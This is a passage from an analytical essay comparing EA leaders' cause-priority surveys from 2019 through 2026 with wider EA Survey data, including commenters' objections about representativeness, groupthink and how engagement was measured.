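Respondents named several things the community might regret in five years: a scandal over people's conduct outside work, careless outreach in politically risky places, and growth kept too close to an inner circle. Some feared groupthink. One suspected that the fashion for spreading EA only through careful one-to-one conversations would lead to groupthink and narrow the movement's demographics.

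Gertler thought the most common theme was a wish for a more welcoming and diverse movement, followed by a wish for higher standards in research and strategy. The critic who had objected to the guest list found it ironic that CEA had gathered these pleas for diversity from such a narrow group, and suspected that a broader group would have made them more strongly.

Other respondents thought the community was putting too much into AI, even though AI received the largest share in the average division of resources. Most likely, different people gave these answers, since a sceptical minority may not show up in an average. Someone could also favour a large share for AI and still worry about the side effects. The respondent who called the focus on AI disproportionate mentioned the frustration of people who could not find a way to contribute to it.

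One respondent feared that the community was betting too heavily on AI and thought it would probably turn out to be a "damp squib". If this meant that AI itself would disappoint, developments since then have contradicted it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These were largely software tasks with checkable answers. METR's estimate in March 2025 was about an hour, on an easier set of tasks.

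### Weirdness and centralisation

A commenter noticed that leaders seemed to fear both too much weirdness and too much intellectual centralisation, and asked whether they disagreed with each other or some held both views. The commenter acknowledged that the two views are compatible, because the movement's intellectual centre might itself be too weird. That explanation works less well if the weirdness comes from people posting wild things online.

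Gertler answered that most people had raised one concern or the other, though some had raised both. Besides the unease about speculative work, he described a sense that the established causes were stagnating, because people seemed content to follow organisations' recommendations without trying to improve on them. The commenter replied that organisations could publicly ask for criticism of their work, or offer prizes for the best criticism, but that few did.

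Another reader objected that "weirdness" covered at least three separate worries. Taking the possible suffering of electrons as an example, the reader said people might worry that mentioning it would put off newcomers, that thinking about it would waste time, or that it would damage EA's reputation. Gertler said that some respondents held each of these worries, but that at the meeting he had mostly heard concern about publicity. Attendees were generally happy for people to study unusual subjects, but did not want a newcomer's first impression of EA to be highly speculative research with no obvious public benefit.

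The objection seems right, and it makes the apparent conflict much smaller. A movement can let people pursue many odd ideas while being careful about which ones it advertises. But if the worry is that people waste time on impractical ideas, the conflict with decentralisation is real, because someone has to decide which ideas are impractical.

The first commenter also saw a danger in publishing complaints of this kind. Two leaders might agree on the ideal balance between talk and action but give opposite advice because they have seen different parts of the community. If leaders call for more of something, people who already have too much of it may add more. The commenter proposed writing descriptions of five levels of a trait and asking each leader to choose the best one. Gertler said CEA would consider the idea if it ran the survey again.

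### The workshop's remedies

In a workshop called "Solutions in EA" at the meeting, participants suggested ways to address the problems and voted on each other's ideas. The most popular suggestions included thanking people more often, profiling people doing valuable work outside AI and biosecurity, and celebrating those with ordinary jobs who give 10% of their income to effective charities. Participants also wanted EA organisations to be much more open about how uncertain their frameworks and advice were.

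One reader called these ideas "pretty vague & aspirational" and asked whether any organisation had left with specific next steps. Gertler, who had not been in the room, said he had quoted from notes of a longer discussion. Several attendees had listed planned actions in a separate survey at the end, but they had not expected CEA to share their answers, so he gave no details.

An 80,000 Hours employee who had attended said she now took more care to show gratitude in careers calls, and had mentioned her coming maternity leave on a podcast to help show that EA need not take over a person's life. She called these small steps and hoped that together they would make the community friendlier. They may well have helped with the complaints about manners, but none of the published suggestions would have provided more managers for overstretched organisations.

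## How the results compare with other surveys

Gertler referred readers to the EA Survey for a more representative picture, and the results of the two 2019 surveys seem to conflict. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, global poverty was the most popular single cause in the wider community, followed by climate change and then AI. Respondents to the Leaders Forum survey put AI well ahead of global health, and the survey's list of causes did not include climate change.

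### The wider community in 2019

The EA Survey asked about causes in two ways. In the first, respondents rated specific causes on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. They were asked to pick one top priority but could pick several, and 278 of the 1,687 people who picked at least one picked more. Global poverty came first even when Rethink Charity combined AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other extinction risks into a single category.

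Respondents then had to pick one of five broad areas: global poverty, animal welfare, meta work, the long-term future (which the form also called catastrophic and existential risk reduction) and "other". Of 2,024 people, 40.8% picked the long-term future, more than any other area.

The labels probably explain a good part of this reversal. Climate change had no broad category, and 46% of those who had made it a top priority picked the long-term future. The 41% who picked the long-term future therefore include many people whose main worry may have been climate change, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the community shared the leaders' view of AI. Most respondents wanted a mix of causes. About 62% rated global poverty at or near the top, but for every listed cause, at least 59% thought it deserved significant resources.

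### Todd's comparison by engagement

Anyone could take the EA Survey, so Todd saw no obvious reason to treat all its respondents as the community whose priorities mattered. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, he divided them by how engaged they rated themselves, from 1 to 5. People who chose 5 considered themselves heavily involved and might lead a local group or work at an EA organisation. Those who chose 4 had typically attended a conference or received career coaching.

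| Group | Longtermist | Meta | Near-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders Forum, ideal portfolio | 54% | 20% | 24% |
| EA Survey, engagement of 5, top cause | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| EA Survey, engagement of 4 or 5, top cause | 43% | about 24% | 33% |

Among people who chose 3, the leading causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Todd concluded that the leaders reflected the community's core, and that the real divide was between the core and people who were new or moderately engaged. He found a similar pattern among EA Forum users and staff of EA organisations. About 450 respondents had chosen 5. He guessed that only 40% of engaged people had taken the survey, which would put the full group at around 1,000.

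The match is close only for people who chose 5, about a fifth of respondents. Todd extended his conclusion to the most engaged half, where support for near-term causes was 33% rather than 24%. He called such differences fairly modest.

A bigger problem, which Todd acknowledged, is that the surveys asked different questions. The EA Survey asked people for their top cause, while the leaders' survey asked how to divide resources among causes, so similar percentages could hide a large difference of opinion. Suppose that everyone would give 60% to the group of causes they favour and 20% to each of the other two. The most engaged EA Survey respondents would then have an average portfolio of 39% longtermist, 31% meta and 30% near-term, which is not very close to the leaders' answers. By the same rule, about 85% of the leaders would have to favour longtermist work to produce an average of 54%. The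 60% is made up, but the average portfolio moves towards an even split whenever people spread resources beyond their favourite cause.

### Did people change their minds or leave?

One commenter doubted that engagement was a neutral way to identify the core. As longtermism became dominant, people who did not share it might have felt less engaged with EA, even if their donations and career plans stayed the same. The scale also treats a job at an EA organisation as a sign of high engagement, so somebody who gives half their salary to malaria charities might be just as committed but choose a lower number.

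Todd had seen this risk of circularity, which was one reason he also looked at EA Forum users. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who had helped prepare the data, thought Forum membership was the more robust measure, because working at EA organisations and going to their conferences select more directly for longtermists. But people who disliked the Forum's longtermist discussions could also leave it.

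Another commenter shared the worry and said that agreement was nothing to celebrate if the people who disagreed had left. Todd replied that he knew many more people who had converted to longtermism than had left because of it, though he was not sure this was true of the whole community. He argued that even if people were leaving, the leaders would still represent the core, and the problem would be that the core's unusual causes put people off.

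Moss pointed to 2019 EA Survey data showing that 42% of the 1,944 people who answered a question about changing causes had a different main cause from when they joined. Among those who described their earlier cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty. Of the people who picked the long-term future as their broad area, 55% had changed causes, compared with 16% of those who picked global poverty. The more engaged people were, the more likely they were to have switched.

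This is good evidence that many people changed their views, but it cannot show how many others left, because people who have left mostly don't take the survey. For near-term causes to have had as much support as longtermist ones among the most engaged, as many near-term supporters would have had to leave as stayed, which would be a lot of people. Moss thought that people who were not longtermists might well have been dropping out before 2017, when comparable data begin.

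The first commenter also questioned some of the apparent conversions to longtermism. She was fairly agnostic about it herself but had put the community's preferences ahead of her own, and she suspected that others felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Todd took this seriously, and added that some changes were misleading in the other direction. He had cared about the long-term future since about 2009 but had not known how to act on it until much later.

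The second commenter pressed Todd on why representativeness mattered, arguing that if leaders ought to reflect the community's priorities, and had presumably changed those priorities themselves, the new agreement seemed "a cause for remorse, not celebration". Todd said he was not taking a stance on its importance. He cared more about how to run a community in which newcomers favour mainstream causes and core members do not. He opposed talking mostly about climate change and global health to attract people, partly because they might feel deceived later.

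Todd's argument weakens the charge that the leaders' views differed greatly from those of the people around them, but it gives less support to their judgement about causes. If the core got its priorities from the leaders, its agreement adds little evidence that those priorities are right.

### The 2023 meeting

CEA sent a survey to 45 people before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, and 41 answered, a far higher response rate than in 2019. CEA also published the names of 31 of the 45, whereas it had kept its 2019 invitation list private.

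Respondents to CEA's 2023 survey wanted, on average, 47% of the community's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). The two AI entries in 2019 averaged about 30%, but the questions were different. In 2023 CEA asked about meta work separately, then asked what goals the community's work as a whole should serve, so recruiting AI safety researchers would have counted towards AI. For a fairer comparison, the table leaves meta work out of the 2019 figures and rescales the rest.

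| Area | 2019, without meta work | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | about 38% | 47% |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | about 11% | 12% |
| Other longtermist work | about 19% | 16% |
| Near-term work for people | about 13% | 14% |
| Near-term work for animals | about 16% | 12% |
| Causes that respondents added | about 2% | not listed |

This cuts the rise in AI's share from 17 percentage points to about nine. With so few respondents, chance alone would typically produce a difference about half that size. Some real increase seems likely, but the guest list had also changed. By 2023 the meeting was for people working in meta EA. When CEA asked separately about meta work, the 2023 respondents gave it 32%, compared with 20% in 2019.

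The 2023 answers may also have been less independent than they look. In an anonymous survey, 23 invitees rated how far their organisation's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), and the average was 4.4. This makes Reese's 2017 worry about counting the same argument twice more pressing. Still, when asked about mistakes the community might be making, three people said its resources were shifting too far towards AI safety.

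The mean estimate of the probability of a Cause X fell from 42.6% in 2019 to 26% in 2023, and the median fell from 36.5% to 10%. Some respondents argued that people in EA had already examined the possible causes carefully and were unlikely to have missed one that large. Other respondents still found the question badly defined, and three refused to answer for that reason. Several of the candidates respondents proposed, such as the possible sentience of digital minds and the governance of a world with very advanced AI, could also be counted as part of AI.

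### The 2024 meeting

AI's share dropped to 26.8% in the 2024 survey, which Rethink Priorities ran with CEA and 80,000 Hours. The list of causes again included meta work, and without it AI's share would have been about 32%, still far below the 47% of a year earlier. People's views are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The 2023 question was different, and CEA had chosen the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on EA's branding and funding. Only 25 people answered in 2024, and their figures for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

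On Rethink Priorities' rescaled figures, global health and farm animal welfare each gained five to six percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while research on causes lost about four. The same caution applies to these gains, because the 2019 question covered money, skills and influence, while the 2024 question covered only money. Global health charities can use a great deal of money without needing many people from EA, so a respondent could have given them a larger share in 2024 without changing their mind.

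A separate question in 2024 covered all resources, and respondents gave 45.2% to longtermist causes, 23.8% to near-term work for animals and 22.6% to near-term work for people. The near-term total of 46% is well above the 2019 figure of 29%, which excludes meta work. But the 2024 question listed two near-term options and only one longtermist option, which may explain some of the increase.

Respondents had 30 minutes for the survey during the meeting. Two of them wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed, and one suggested giving the hardest questions to working groups.

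The answers about skills changed less. Respondents rated each skill from 1 to 7, much as a commenter had proposed in 2019. Leadership and strategy scored highest, at 6.8, and training in philosophy scored lowest, at 3.0. Management and expertise in government and policy scored highly, as they had in 2019. Media skills also scored highly, though CEA had invited some people because they worked in communications and fundraising.

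Rethink Priorities also tried to measure how replaceable a new employee was. On average, respondents valued hiring their first choice over their second at about $89,000 for a junior job and $455,000 for a senior one. They valued filling the job, rather than leaving it empty, at $272,000 and $1.45 million. By these figures, the second choice would provide about two-thirds of the value of the first, which fits agent18's view that organisations had plenty of good applicants. But respondents found these questions particularly difficult, so the ratio is very rough.

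### The wider community in 2024

By 2024 the wider community rated AI about as highly as global health. Ballan (2026) reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of about 1,850 EA Survey respondents put each cause at or near the top. Biosecurity followed with 62%. Animal welfare had joined the leading causes, while climate change, which ranked second in 2019, had fallen towards the bottom.

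Engagement was still the strongest predictor of people's priorities, and Moss and Schmiess had found the same association between engagement and support for longtermist and meta causes in the 2020 survey. The 2024 EA Survey also asked how to divide resources between broad groups of causes, so Todd's claim can now be tested more fairly by comparing portfolios with portfolios.

| Group, 2024 | Longtermist | Near-term, people | Near-term, animals |
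|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Coordination Forum | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| EA Survey, highly engaged | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| EA Survey, everyone | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |

Less engaged respondents to the EA Survey gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term work for people. The gap between forum attendees and highly engaged respondents was therefore smaller than the gap between highly engaged respondents and everyone else, roughly as Todd had argued. The survey's averages for all respondents add up to about 106% once other causes are included, so small differences are not meaningful.

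The 2023 comparison supports him much less. In a supplementary community survey that winter, which about 600 people took at least in part, respondents gave AI 23% and global health 30%. Leaders at the forum a few months earlier had given AI 47% and near-term work to help people 14%. Neither survey had a separate category for meta work. The community figures did not change dramatically when the analysts looked only at highly engaged people. How closely the leaders' views match those of the core community seems to depend a lot on which leaders CEA invites and how the survey question is framed.

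### The 2026 Summit

The forum was still running in 2025, when Moore and Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can wrote a memo on charitable giving for it. CEA does not seem to have published a survey of that meeting. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no EA Survey in 2025 either.

The most recent comparable data come from a different CEA meeting, the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, for people working on AI safety and other existential risks. CEA surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. After the 2024 survey, Moss had suggested that asking whether a cause should get more or less might be easier than asking for a percentage. The Summit survey did this, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

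Respondents most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average rating for this work was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) averaged −0.14. This average was negative almost entirely because of respondents who expected AI capable of automating over 90% of jobs to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

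These scores cannot be compared with the 2019 percentages. Someone could think misalignment deserves the largest share and still want slightly less for it, because it already gets so much. A commenter also found the question ambiguous, since some people may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others voted for every risk to get more.

When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research. These choices are broadly in line with the demand for policy expertise in 2019.

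The same commenter objected to how CEA had chosen the attendees, as others had in 2019. He estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. They had also received widely read memos promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover, so he saw the results as largely amplifying existing voices. Another commenter listed five schools of thought he considered distinct from the dominant one, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the five had been decently represented.

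A CEA organiser accepted that the guest list leaned towards one set of views but thought the memos had mattered less. The organiser said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, but did not have full data on this.
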